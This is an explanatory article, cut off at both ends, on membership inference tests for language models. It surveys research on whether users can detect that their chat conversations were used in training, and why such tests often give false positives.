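| G-Drift | Weights and gradients | Known members and non-members | No |

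## How well membership scores work at each stage of training

Pre-training on a conversation usually lowers the model's loss on it only slightly. The model typically trains on the conversation once, among billions of other texts, and later weight updates can partly undo the effect.

### How much room a model has for one text

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures how many bits of information a model can hold about its training data. A text's total surprise, calculated with base-2 logarithms, is roughly the number of bits needed to store the text with the model's help. The message about Odile needs about 45 bits.

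A model that knows English can compress that message well without having trained on it. To separate this general knowledge from memorization, Morris and colleagues bring in a reference model that stands for what a good model would know anyway:

memorized bits = bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models

When both models are available, the calculation uses whichever gives the message the higher probability. If the message takes 52 bits to encode with the reference model and 45 with the target, the target has memorized 7 bits of it. If it takes only 44 bits with the reference model, the figure is zero.

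Researchers measured the most a model can memorize by training small models on random strings of tokens, which contain no general patterns to learn. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. As the amount of random data grew, the total memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorized individual passages until they reached this limit. With more data than that, they memorized less about each passage and became better at predicting new text.

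Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 29 billion bits. Divided equally, that is about 0.002 bits per token, or 4 bits for a 2,000-token conversation, which is less than it takes to specify one random letter of the alphabet. Capacity isn't divided equally in practice. A passage that hundreds of websites quote probably takes up far more than its share, which leaves even less for an ordinary conversation.

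Morris and colleagues then asked when plain loss can still tell members from non-members. They trained models on web text cut into pieces of 64 tokens and measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members flagged. In their set-up, guessing gives 0.5. They fitted a curve to the results and checked it on larger models. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, it did fairly well:

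| Pieces of text in training | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 77 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 171 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The curve predicts 0.5 for models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a range that Morris and colleagues say includes all contemporary language models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter.

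This prediction applies to the average text scored by plain loss. A conversation is usually much longer than 64 tokens, and a better score might detect traces of training that plain loss misses.

### The strongest test on pre-training data

Michael Duan and colleagues had already found in 2024 that the scores that need less compute did little better than guessing on pre-training data when members and non-members came from the same collections. The scores may have been too crude, or the trace left by training may have been too faint for any score to detect. Hayes and colleagues tried to find out which was true with LiRA, which compares the target model with models trained with and without each text.

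They trained their models once on each text, with about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, a well-known rule for how much data suits a model of a given size. With 128 reference models per attack, LiRA's AUC was:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
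| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

So a single training pass does leave a detectable trace, and the scores that need less compute missed some of it. But even a test that requires 128 training runs stays below 0.7, and scores that need less compute are unlikely to do better under the same conditions.

The numbers rise and fall as models get larger, and Hayes and colleagues don't fully explain why. Possible reasons include small differences between training runs and the choice of scaling law. The 0.553 at 1 billion parameters is therefore not good evidence of a decline that continues to frontier models. When the researchers kept the training set at 8.3 million texts and changed only the model size, LiRA identified more members as models got larger. But developers usually increase the data along with the model size.

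Training on less data doesn't always make membership easier to detect. With a 140-million-parameter model and a single pass over the data, the AUC peaked at 0.753 for about 1 million texts and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large sets. A model that trains once on 50,000 texts may get too little training to memorize much.

### Repetition, order and length

Repeating the training data had a clearer effect. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset, and LiRA had an AUC of 0.620. They also trained the same kind of model for two passes over half the dataset, which kept the total amount of training the same. The AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. In another experiment, they trained a 140-million-parameter model for ten passes over its data, and the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

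A second pass over the training data separated members from non-members better on average, but did not significantly improve the true positive rate at very low false positive rates. Repetition therefore did not add many cases that a tester could call with confidence, which are the cases someone would need to accuse a company.

Texts used late in training were easier to detect than texts used early, probably because later training had less time to overwrite them. Longer texts and texts with rarer words also tended to be easier to detect. A long conversation on an obscure subject, used near the end of training, would be the best candidate for a test, but the user doesn't know when in training the company used it.

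Hayes and colleagues also repeated the training with different random seeds, which change the order of the data, and compared the verdicts on each text. Many verdicts flipped, and even at modest false positive rates, many were statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The same test could therefore classify a conversation as a member for one model and a non-member for another, even if a company trained both models on it.

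The most confident verdicts were also often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Half of the texts were members, so picking 1,000 at random would have given about 500 members. LiRA did clearly better than that, but a user who accused a company on this basis would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and more often if fewer than half of the suspected conversations had been used in training.

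### A benchmark with real conversations

Those models were trained on web text and never became assistants. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested membership scores on finished assistants, covering every stage of their training, and some of the texts it used are real conversations from WildChat. (This is a different team from the one that devised Min-K%.) The assistants were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Their developers published all the training data, so anyone can look up whether a text is a member.

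The harder part was finding non-members that resemble the members. Shi and colleagues took them from the same sources, such as WildChat conversations that the OLMo developers had left out. They kept a candidate only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data, and the average was 5.3%. Duan and colleagues had allowed up to 80%, and the overlap in their benchmark was above 30% for every kind of text they measured. Some of their near-chance results may therefore come from "non-members" that were partly in the training data.

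Next, Shi and colleagues chose members to match the non-members. A program swapped texts in and out until the two groups had the same number of texts, nearly the same number of tokens and similar word frequencies. The program also matched dates where they were available. For three of the sources, they also matched quality by taking texts from just above and just below the developers' quality cut-off.

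As a check, they trained a classifier on the words alone, with no access to OLMo. If it could tell members from non-members, the groups would still differ in some way unrelated to training. Its AUC was within 0.02 of 0.5 for each of the nine kinds of text in the benchmark. For the WildChat conversations alone it was 0.53, well within the range expected by chance for such a small sample.

Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods. The zlib score, one of the oldest and simplest, had the best average AUC, at 0.68. Min-K% had 0.66, plain loss 0.65, the neighbour score 0.59 and Min-K%++ 0.56. CAMIA had 0.65 without labeled examples and 0.68 with them. They did not test LiRA because it would have required retraining OLMo 2 many times.

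The labeled version of CAMIA fell to 0.61 when its examples came from other kinds of text. An auditor can't assume that a detector trained on known members and non-members from the web will work on chats.

Methods based on the model's replies are the closest in the benchmark to what someone could try with an ordinary account. They did worst, no better than guessing. One prompts the model to complete a text and includes the text's source in the prompt. It had an AUC of 0.49. Another collects many replies to the same prompt and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. It had an AUC of 0.52. A multiple-choice quiz similar to DE-COP had 0.49, even though Shi and colleagues scored it with token probabilities that a chatbot user wouldn't get. The comparison did not include N-gram coverage.

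### What the results mean for someone's chats

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. The last column below covers only the eight methods that Shi and colleagues call effective, meaning those with an overall AUC of at least 0.60.

| Text | Stage | AUC, all methods | AUC, effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pre-training | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Web pages about math | Pre-training | 0.54 | 0.57 |
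| General web pages | Pre-training | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | Mid-training | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K school math problems | Mid-training | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| WildChat conversations | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Preference data with WildChat prompts | Preference tuning | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MATH competition problems | Reinforcement learning | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K problems with worked examples | Reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.90 |

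The WildChat conversations are the closest match to a company's own chat logs. OLMo 2 trained on each of them twice, late in the process. That should have made them easier to detect than a conversation that went into pre-training once, but the effective methods still reached only 0.62.

If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.62 means that a test with a 1% false positive rate catches about 3% of the conversations the company trained on. A flag from this test would roughly triple the odds that the company used a conversation. If the user put those odds at one to ten beforehand, they would now be about three to ten, so the company probably still didn't use it.

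Even the 0.62 is uncertain. For each model size, the test set held only 64 to 66 WildChat conversations that were members and as many that were not. At that size, random guessing gives an AUC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of tests. Averaging over models and methods helps less than it seems to, because the tests reuse the same conversations. The result is good evidence that detection is hard, but weaker evidence that it works at all.

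Most methods also used no more than the first 1,024 tokens of a text, while the WildChat conversations averaged about 2,300. Scoring the rest might help, since longer texts were easier to detect in experiments by Hayes and colleagues. But CAMIA's signals were strongest near the beginning of a text, so the gain could be small.

### Preference data

For preference data, the scores did no better than guessing, probably because the OLMo developers took only the users' prompts from WildChat and had other models, along with earlier versions of OLMo 2, write new replies. GPT-4o rated these replies, and the developers then trained OLMo 2 on pairs of one higher-rated and one lower-rated reply.

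Preference training, like supervised fine-tuning, uses the user's words only as context. It makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, but even the better reply need not end up with a much lower loss. Tests that look for unusually low loss therefore have little signal to detect.

If a company uses chats in this way, a user's prompt may well have affected the model even if every membership score comes back negative. The reply the user received is not in the data, so testing it would be pointless. A company could also build its preference data from the original replies, such as two answers that a user compared. The benchmark has no such data, so the 0.50 may not apply to it.

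### Why math problems stand out

GSM8K is a set of short arithmetic word problems for school pupils, with solutions. The scores detected these problems far better than they detected any conversation. The difference is not due to the subject, since the effective methods had an AUC of only 0.61 on math questions from an online forum and 0.57 on web pages about math.

According to Shi and colleagues, exact repetition doesn't explain the difference in AUC either. The general web pages appeared in the training data nine times on average and had an AUC of 0.62, but the MATH problems, in the form used for reinforcement learning, appeared 1.5 times and had an AUC of 0.74.

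Two other explanations seem plausible, though the benchmark doesn't test them. One is that the problems have similar lengths, vocabulary and difficulty. A model that hadn't trained on any of them would have a similar loss on each, so a small drop for the members would be easy to notice. Conversations vary more. For example, a thank-you note and a question about a rare disease have very different losses even before the model trains on either, and that difference can hide a drop of the same size.

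The other possible explanation is that a count of exact copies misses rewritten ones. The OLMo 2 data includes MetaMath and OpenMathInstruct 2, which developers built largely by rewriting and extending problems from GSM8K and MATH. The model may therefore have trained on many variations of the same problem. If so, a chat that a developer rewrites into fifty exercises could also become easier to detect, even though its original text was never in the training data.

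The 0.90 is weak evidence that membership scores would work for a mathematician's unpublished proof, because a proof in a long, meandering conversation is more like the WildChat texts or the forum questions than a set of uniform school problems.

### When the two groups don't match

All these results depend on members and non-members being alike. To see how much, Shi and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark for seven of the nine kinds of text, keeping the non-members but replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones. The new members were also in the training data, so a reliable score should have had about the same AUC on both versions.

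None of the scores was reliable in this sense. Each method's AUC changed significantly for at least three of the seven kinds of text, and the largest change was 0.42. On web pages about math, the AUC rose by 0.29 for plain loss but fell by 0.31 for the zlib score, so whether detection seemed to work well depended on which score was used.

Random selection had changed the members in ways unrelated to membership. The scientific papers were almost nine years older on average, and the most common non-Latin script in the preference data changed from Chinese to Cyrillic. Chat logs differ from one another at least as much. If a user compares their own medical questions from 2024 with a stranger's coding questions from 2026, a large gap in scores is weak evidence that the model was trained on either.

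### Models fine-tuned on small private sets

Detection should be much easier when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of its own conversations. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. That is 10 million tokens, or about one token for every 800 parameters, so the model's capacity is no longer the main constraint.

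The number of passes matters more. Morris and colleagues trained small models for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, which amounts to about 500 passes over a set of 4 million sequences. This repetition partly explains why plain loss could do so well on small datasets, so their results don't show that one pass over 5,000 conversations would be equally easy to detect. Developers often go over a fine-tuning set several times because it is small. If the law firm does this, each conversation has more chances to affect the model, and little training follows that could erase the effect.

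The tester also has a better point of comparison, the open-weight model from before the fine-tuning. That model has not trained on the firm's conversations, so the tester can subtract its loss from the fine-tuned model's loss. This has the same flaw as subtracting an older chatbot model's loss, because a general improvement at legal conversations can look like membership.

Self-prompt calibration, which Wenjie Fu and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to correct for this without access to similar data. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the method works as follows:

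1. Prompt the fine-tuned model to generate text, which should resemble its fine-tuning data in subject and style.
2. Fine-tune a reference model on that generated text.
3. Make slightly altered versions of the suspected conversation, and use them to measure how far each model favors the original wording.
4. Compare the two models. If the fine-tuned model favors the original wording much more than the reference model does, count this as evidence of membership.

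The reference model learns how the firm's conversations usually sound, but ideally not what any particular one contains. If the fine-tuned model reproduces real conversations in step 1, the reference model will train on them too, and the difference between the two models will shrink for the conversations that the fine-tuned model memorized best.

Strong results on fine-tuned models often come from test conditions that make membership easier to detect, as in the G-Drift experiments and the DetCon benchmark. In DetCon, the "members" are answers written by a fine-tuned model and the "non-members" are answers written by the same model before fine-tuning, so a test can separate them by style alone. DetCon also uses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Shi and colleagues warn that results from LoRA may not apply to full training.

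The WildChat result contrasts with the law firm result. OLMo 2 also went through its fine-tuning data twice, but that data had over 850,000 prompts, and preference tuning and reinforcement learning came afterwards. Training on a large company's chat data would probably look more like this than like training on the law firm's 5,000 conversations.

### Reinforcement learning

The AUC of 0.90 for GSM8K problems in the reinforcement learning data looks surprising. The model trains on its own answers at this stage, so it should retain less of a user's wording than at any other stage.

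But OLMo 2 had already trained on the same problems, with their solutions, in mid-training. A search for exact copies of the whole text would miss these earlier copies, because the developers put eight worked examples in front of each problem for reinforcement learning. The scores may therefore reflect mid-training. The same is true of the MATH problems, since rewritten versions were probably in the earlier data. The benchmark therefore can't show whether these scores can detect reinforcement learning on its own.

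In 2025, Yongding Tao and colleagues designed a test for this stage called Self-Critique. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, so they expect a model to have trouble finding a second approach to a problem it has trained on. The tester asks the model for a solution and then for a different one, and measures at each token how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If the pattern is very similar in both solutions, the test flags the problem as a member of the training data.

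To test Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues built their own benchmark. Among other things, they added half of the problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American math competition, to a model's reinforcement learning data and held back the other half. Shi and colleagues point out that Tao and colleagues did not explicitly check that the two halves matched. When Shi and colleagues ran Self-Critique on the preference and reinforcement learning data of OLMo 2, its average AUC was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

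Self-Critique also needs a task the model can solve in more than one way. It might work on chats where the user asked for a proof or a program. In a chat about a family conflict, it's hard to say what would count as a different solution, or what similarity between two pieces of advice would show.

### From open models to frontier models

The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters, and the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the training data that a similar benchmark would need. Applying these results to their models therefore involves some guesswork.

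Pre-training data is probably hard to detect in other models too. Shi and colleagues repeated part of their test on three open models outside the OLMo family. For web pages and web math, the AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.64, and every method was within 0.04 of its result on an OLMo 2 model of similar size. The reasoning about capacity also supports this conclusion for frontier models, as long as they train on many tokens per parameter and use most texts only once or a few times.

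The effect of size is less clear because the larger models also had more repetition in their training data. The average AUC of the effective methods that need no labels rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion, then appeared to level off, reaching 0.69 at 32 billion. The 13- and 32-billion versions had more mid-training data, with more repetition of some sources. The 32-billion version was also trained on its pre-training data for about one and a half passes, compared with one for the two smallest. Some of the rise could come from this repetition, and four models are too few to separate its effect from that of size.

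Newer models aren't necessarily harder to test. On GSM8K, the five best methods that need no labels had an average AUC of 0.87 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.97 for its successor, OLMo 3, at the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 0.97 and 0.99.

The WildChat result matters most for chat logs but is the least certain to carry over to other models, because it comes from one model family and a small number of conversations. A company that picks a few thousand excellent conversations and trains on them five times near the end of training could leave a much stronger trace than OLMo 2's developers did. Training once on a billion conversations in mid-training could leave a weaker one. Outsiders don't know which of these a company does. The company could find out how detectable its users' conversations are by holding back a random sample before training and comparing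 the sample's scores with those of the conversations it used.

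## Pooling the evidence of many conversations

Even Hayes and colleagues' 128-model test stayed below an AUC of 0.7 when judging one text at a time. Someone with many conversations can still use a weak score by averaging it over all of them. Each score depends partly on chance, such as an odd word or a predictable sentence, but these effects tend to cancel out in the average. The effect of training remains because it moves the scores of conversations in the training data in the same direction.

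### The arithmetic

On the WildChat conversations in the OLMO-DETECT benchmark, membership scores had an average AUC of 0.60. Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.60 then puts the two averages about 0.36 standard deviations apart. Averaging the scores of n independent conversations leaves this gap unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √n, so that

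separation = 0.36 × √n

| Conversations pooled | Separation | AUC | Detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.79 | 12% |
| 50 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 200 | 5.1 | above 0.99 | above 99% |

From 50 conversations per person, a tester who accepts one false accusation in 100 would identify 58% of the people whose conversations the company used, compared with about 2% from one conversation per person.

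The table assumes that the company trained on every conversation in the pool. If it used a random half of them, the gap between the averages halves, and the tester needs four times as many conversations to make up for it.

The calculation also assumes that the scores are independent. Fifty conversations about the same software bug share much of their vocabulary, so a chance effect in one is likely to recur in the others. If the scores of any two conversations by the same user have a correlation of 0.1, 50 conversations provide about as much evidence as 8.5 independent ones, and the detection rate falls from 58% to about 10%. At that correlation, even thousands of conversations would provide no more evidence than ten independent ones.

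The other assumption is that the tester has a matched control group of texts that resemble the suspected ones but were not used in training. Suppose a user writes in short, plain sentences that any model predicts easily, so that even without training, the user's scores are 0.2 standard deviations closer than the control group's to those expected of training data. This raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.7% for one conversation, 18% for 50, and 98% for 500, because pooling amplifies a bias shared by the conversations in the same way as it amplifies the effect of training.

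Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, ran into this problem with posts by a single blogger. They shuffled the posts, split them into groups and trained a model on one group. Then they ran a pooled test on two of the other groups, treating one as the suspected data and the other as the control. The model had trained on neither, but the test wrongly reported training in all five versions of the experiment. A classifier given only the text could barely distinguish the two groups, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.59.

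In each version, Zhao and colleagues took between 5 and 25 passages from every post. Passages from one post share a subject, so 25 of them provide far less evidence than 25 independent texts. This probably explains part of the error. Cutting ten long conversations into 250 excerpts would cause the same problem.

### How much pooling helped in an experiment

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured the effect of pooling on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text, and held back a random part, which provides well-matched non-members. Puerto and colleagues combined ten simple scores for each passage, then pooled the passages. The last column below is the AUC that the square-root rule predicts for 500 independent passages.

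| Text | AUC, one passage | AUC, 500 documents | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

These results are for the model with 6.9 billion parameters. The close match is partly luck, because the papers are long enough to supply several passages each, and the rule would predict a higher AUC if all the passages were independent. The Hacker News result also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

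Pooling can't help if the score for a single passage contains no information. On code from GitHub, the AUC was 0.49 for one passage and 0.50 for 500 documents. Puerto and colleagues conclude that pooling becomes worthwhile once the AUC for a single passage exceeds 0.51.

Fine-tuning made the pooled test much stronger. After a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained for four further passes over a small set of Wikipedia articles, the test's AUC was still only 0.58 for one passage, but it was above 0.9 for 100 documents. This setup is closer to that of a law firm fine-tuning a model on its own conversations than to that of a chatbot company with millions of users.

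### Testing for a person's writing

User inference tests other texts by the same person, so it doesn't require the original conversations, which the user may have deleted or may not want to send to the company again. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* that a model fine-tuned on some of a person's emails should also get better at predicting their other emails.

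The tester collects m texts by the person and compares the fine-tuned model with a reference model that has not trained on the person's data, such as the same model before fine-tuning:

user score = (1/m) × Σ [log p(text i, fine-tuned model) − log p(text i, reference model)]

A high score suggests that the person's writing was in the fine-tuning data. Computing the score requires token probabilities, as do the loss-based scores for single texts.

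Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, GPT-Neo, on three sets of text. They held back a tenth of each user's texts from the fine-tuning and used only those for the test. The test's AUC was 0.88 for 136 email senders at the energy company Enron, 0.66 for 2,839 news websites (each treated as one user), and 0.56 for 5,194 Reddit users.

Pooling helped less than the square-root rule predicts. For the news websites, the AUC rose from 0.62 with one article to 0.68 with 50. If the articles had been independent, 50 would have raised it to about 0.98, and two or three would have been enough to reach 0.68. More articles give a better estimate of how much the model improved on a particular website's writing. But the model improves more on some websites than on others whether or not it trained on them, and extra articles can't remove that difference.

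The test also had a low detection rate on the emails, despite its high AUC. At a 1% false positive rate, it found only 4.4% of the senders whose emails were in the fine-tuning data. If the scores had followed bell curves with the same AUC, it would have found about 25%. Neither figure is precise with so few senders, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the bell-curve table to support an accusation.

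Kandpal and colleagues also worked out which users are easiest to find. If the models fit their training data perfectly and the reference model's data differs only in leaving out this user, the expected user score has an upper limit:

expected user score ≤ α × χ²

Here α is the user's share of the fine-tuning data, and χ² measures how much the user's writing differs from everyone else's. A user who supplies 300 of a million equally weighted conversations has an α of 0.0003, so only very distinctive writing could produce a high score.

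Experiments support this. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same ten-token phrase into every comment by a Reddit user, the AUC rose from 0.56 to 0.65. With news websites altered in a similar way, cutting the number of articles per website in the fine-tuning data from 100 to 5 lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost chance. Someone who pastes the same unusual instructions into every chat may therefore be easier to find than someone who writes ordinary questions, although the experiments did not include conversations with chatbots.

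Protecting each text separately does not fully protect the person who wrote it. Applying differential privacy to each email lowered the AUC from 0.88 to between 0.65 and 0.68. The AUC stayed well above chance because each sender contributes many emails.

### Pooling within one long document

Someone with a single very long conversation could try to pool the evidence inside it. Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, developed such a test for whole documents and tried it on OpenLLaMA, an open model with known training data. Their best version works as follows:

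1. Run the model through the document in windows of 128 tokens and record the probability of each actual token, along with the model's highest probability at that position.
2. Compute (1 − highest probability + actual probability) ÷ the token's usual frequency, so that common words don't dominate.
3. Take the negative logarithms of these values and make a histogram with 1,000 bins.
4. Train a classifier on the histograms of known members and non-members, and apply it to the suspected document.

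The histogram preserves details that averaging removes. On books, the AUC was 0.86 with the histogram, compared with 0.62 with simple summary statistics. At a 1% false positive rate, the test found about 19% of the books in the training data. For scientific papers, the AUC was 0.68 and the detection rate was about 6%.

Several of the same researchers later found that these results did not show membership. The non-members had come online later than the members, and the two groups used different words. In *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a classifier that only counted words and never queried the model had an AUC of 0.89 on the books, even with the first and last tenth of each book removed, and 0.69 on the papers. When the researchers used a random split of papers from the Pile instead, document-level tests did barely better than guessing. Puerto and colleagues' own method got 0.70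 for single papers from the Pile, but only 0.52 with a smaller model. There may be some evidence to pool within a long document, but much less than the first results suggested.

Most conversations are also too short for this. The original experiments left out documents under 5,000 tokens, while the WildChat conversations in OLMO-DETECT averaged about 2,300.

### Dataset inference

Dataset inference tests whether a model was trained on a whole set of texts, such as a writer's blog or a user's chat history. Maini, Jia and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *LLM Dataset Inference*. They found that a score that worked on one kind of text often failed on another, so they combined 52 scores, many of them close variants, and learned their weights from the data.

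The tester needs two sets of texts, the suspected ones and a matched control group that the developer could not have trained on. The test has four steps:

1. Divide each set at random into halves A and B.
2. Compute the 52 scores for every text.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear formula that gives suspected texts a value near 0 and control texts a value near 1.
4. Apply the formula to the B halves, and use a t-test to check whether the suspected texts have a lower average than the control texts.

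The separate B halves matter because, with 52 scores and a small number of texts, some weighting will separate almost any two groups by chance. A formula that has only fitted noise should fail on texts that were not used to choose it.

The t-test produces a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspected texts and the two sets were otherwise alike. A p-value of 0.01 does not mean there is a 99% chance that the company trained on the texts. If the control group is a poor match, the p-value can be tiny even when the model did not train on the suspected texts.

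Maini and colleagues repeated the test with ten random divisions into halves and combined the p-values cautiously:

combined p = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₀)

Ten p-values of 0.01 give a combined value of about 0.096, just below the 0.1 threshold they used. Someone accusing a company would want a stricter threshold, since 0.1 allows up to one false alarm in ten even when the sets match.

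Maini and colleagues tested a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters on 20 parts of the Pile, including an archive of Ubuntu chat-room messages. With 1,000 texts from each set, the p-value was 0.01 for one part and below 0.001 for the other 19. When they compared two sets of texts the model had not been trained on, every p-value was at least 0.58. For more than half of the parts, about 100 texts were enough to detect training.

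Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested dataset inference on four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, using 2,000 documents per set. These conditions are nearly ideal, because the Pile comes with a random control group. Dataset inference gave the right answer in 28 of 32 cases, and in the other four it failed to detect training on general web pages. Across a wider range of models and data, dataset inference and two related methods were right in 201 of 335 cases. Dataset inference gave false positives when the control texts differed from the suspected ones.

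A chat user's control group would have to be similar conversations that the company could not have trained on, and few people have any.

### Questioning a model about a person

The pooled tests so far need token probabilities. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) uses only the model's replies to test whether information about a particular person or organization was in the training data, wherever it appeared. Facts about one person may be scattered over many texts, and a model can learn them without being able to repeat any single text.

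For each person, the tester writes a prompt that gives the name and up to 20 related names or facts as clues, then asks who the person is. The tester repeats the question with the clues in a different order, with only some of the clues, with one clue replaced by a false one, or with more randomness in the model's output. Another version starts with the name alone and adds the clues one at a time. A second program measures how similar the answers are in meaning, and a classifier uses these similarities to decide whether the person was in the training data. The method assumes that a model that has learned about someone will give consistent answers.

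On OpenLLaMA, reordering the clues gave an AUC of 0.97 for people. At a 1% false positive rate, using different subsets of the clues worked better and found up to 72.5% of the people in the training data. The best AUC for organizations was lower, at 0.89, perhaps because information about them is more scattered. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, whose training data is not public, the best AUC for people was 0.94.

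However, the way Zhu and Yang made their non-members casts doubt on these results. They invented each one by joining half of one real name to half of another and adding clues from unrelated Wikipedia pages, while the real people came with clues from their own pages. If the clues include a football club, its manager and two teammates, a model may consistently answer that the person is a footballer even if it never trained on anything about them. The clues for an invented person don't fit together, and Qwen sometimes replied that the list looked random. The test may therefore partly measure whether the clues make sense together. Invented people with coherent clues would be a better control group.

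The method is also a poor fit for chat logs. The people in the experiment came from Wikipedia, and many other texts may mention them. A private person may appear in only a few conversations. If the test detects that person, the information could have come from a website or a public record instead.

### Heavy users, companies and single conversations

A heavy user with 300 sessions has the most to gain from pooling, but the gain depends on how many of those sessions the company trained on, which the user can't tell. If the company trained on all of them and the bell-curve assumptions hold, pooling a score with an AUC of 0.60 per conversation would make detection nearly certain. If the company picked a random 5% of the sessions, pooling all 300 would work slightly less well than testing one conversation that was certain to be in the training data if the company had used any.

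An ordinary account also allows only reply-based methods. These had AUCs of about 0.5, roughly chance level, in OLMO-DETECT, so they provide almost no evidence to pool.

A company can pool conversations from many employees. Different writers and tasks make the scores more independent, but shared templates and product names can bias all of them in the same direction. Conversations from business accounts, which chatbot companies don't train on by default, would be a poor control group for those from employees' personal accounts if employees use the two for different work. A company is also better placed than an individual to bring in an auditor who can get token probabilities from the developer, as Maini and colleagues propose. A positive result would be evidence that the developer trained on some of the company's conversations, but wouldn't show whether a particular trade secret was among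 them.

Pooling offers little to someone worried about one sensitive conversation. They could cut the conversation into pieces, but the pieces share a subject and a writer, and the score for the whole conversation already draws on most of that evidence. Testing their other conversations could show whether the company trains on their chats at all. But the test by Puerto and colleagues still flagged collections in which a fifth of the texts were non-members, so the company could have left out the sensitive conversation even if the test flags the collection.

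## False positives and the missing control group

A membership test with a low false positive rate can still be wrong most of the time it flags a conversation. Suppose 1% of the conversations people test are members, and the test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Among 10,000 conversations, it flags 10 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only 10 of the 109 flags, or about 9%, are right.

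| Share of tested conversations that are members | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 50% | 500 | 50 | 91% |

A user rarely knows which row applies. For someone who never opted out, the starting chance that a conversation was used might be near 50% if the company trains on much of what its terms allow, or far below 1% if it picks a few thousand excellent conversations out of billions. A negative result changes little because the test misses 90% of members. If it doesn't flag a conversation that had a 1% chance of being a member, that chance falls only to 0.9%.

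The calculation also assumes a 1% false positive rate, which testers estimate from a control group. If the control texts differ from the suspected ones, the real rate could be 3%. The test would then raise 297 false flags, and only about 3% of all flags would be correct.

### LiRA under realistic conditions

Even LiRA, the test that compares a target model with reference models, suffers from this problem. Earlier evaluations usually made half the examples members and set the threshold with the target's own labeled data, which a real tester doesn't have. For *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, researchers trained 256 models per setting, treated each in turn as the target, and took the threshold from the other 255. They aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images, the average share of flags that were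 right was:

| Training of the models | Half are members | 10% are members | 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted, as in the original LiRA experiments | 99.9% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| With standard measures against overfitting | 98.4% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| The same, starting from a pretrained model | 91.5% | 70.8% | 49.1% |

These averages count every model equally, which hides how badly the test can fail on a single model. In the middle row, the false positive rate averaged 0.033%, 33 times the target, while the test caught only 0.22% of members. The false positive rate varied so much between models that one or a few with a misplaced threshold probably account for most of the false flags. If 1% of the examples are members, only about 6% of the flags pooled from all 256 models are correct. Someone testing a single commercial model couldn't tell whether its threshold was misplaced.

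In 12 runs of the procedure with different random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time.

These models classified images and purchase records, so the exact figures don't apply to chatbots. But a language model that trains only once on most of its texts overfits little, so its results would probably be closer to the lower rows.

### Why a membership score is not proof

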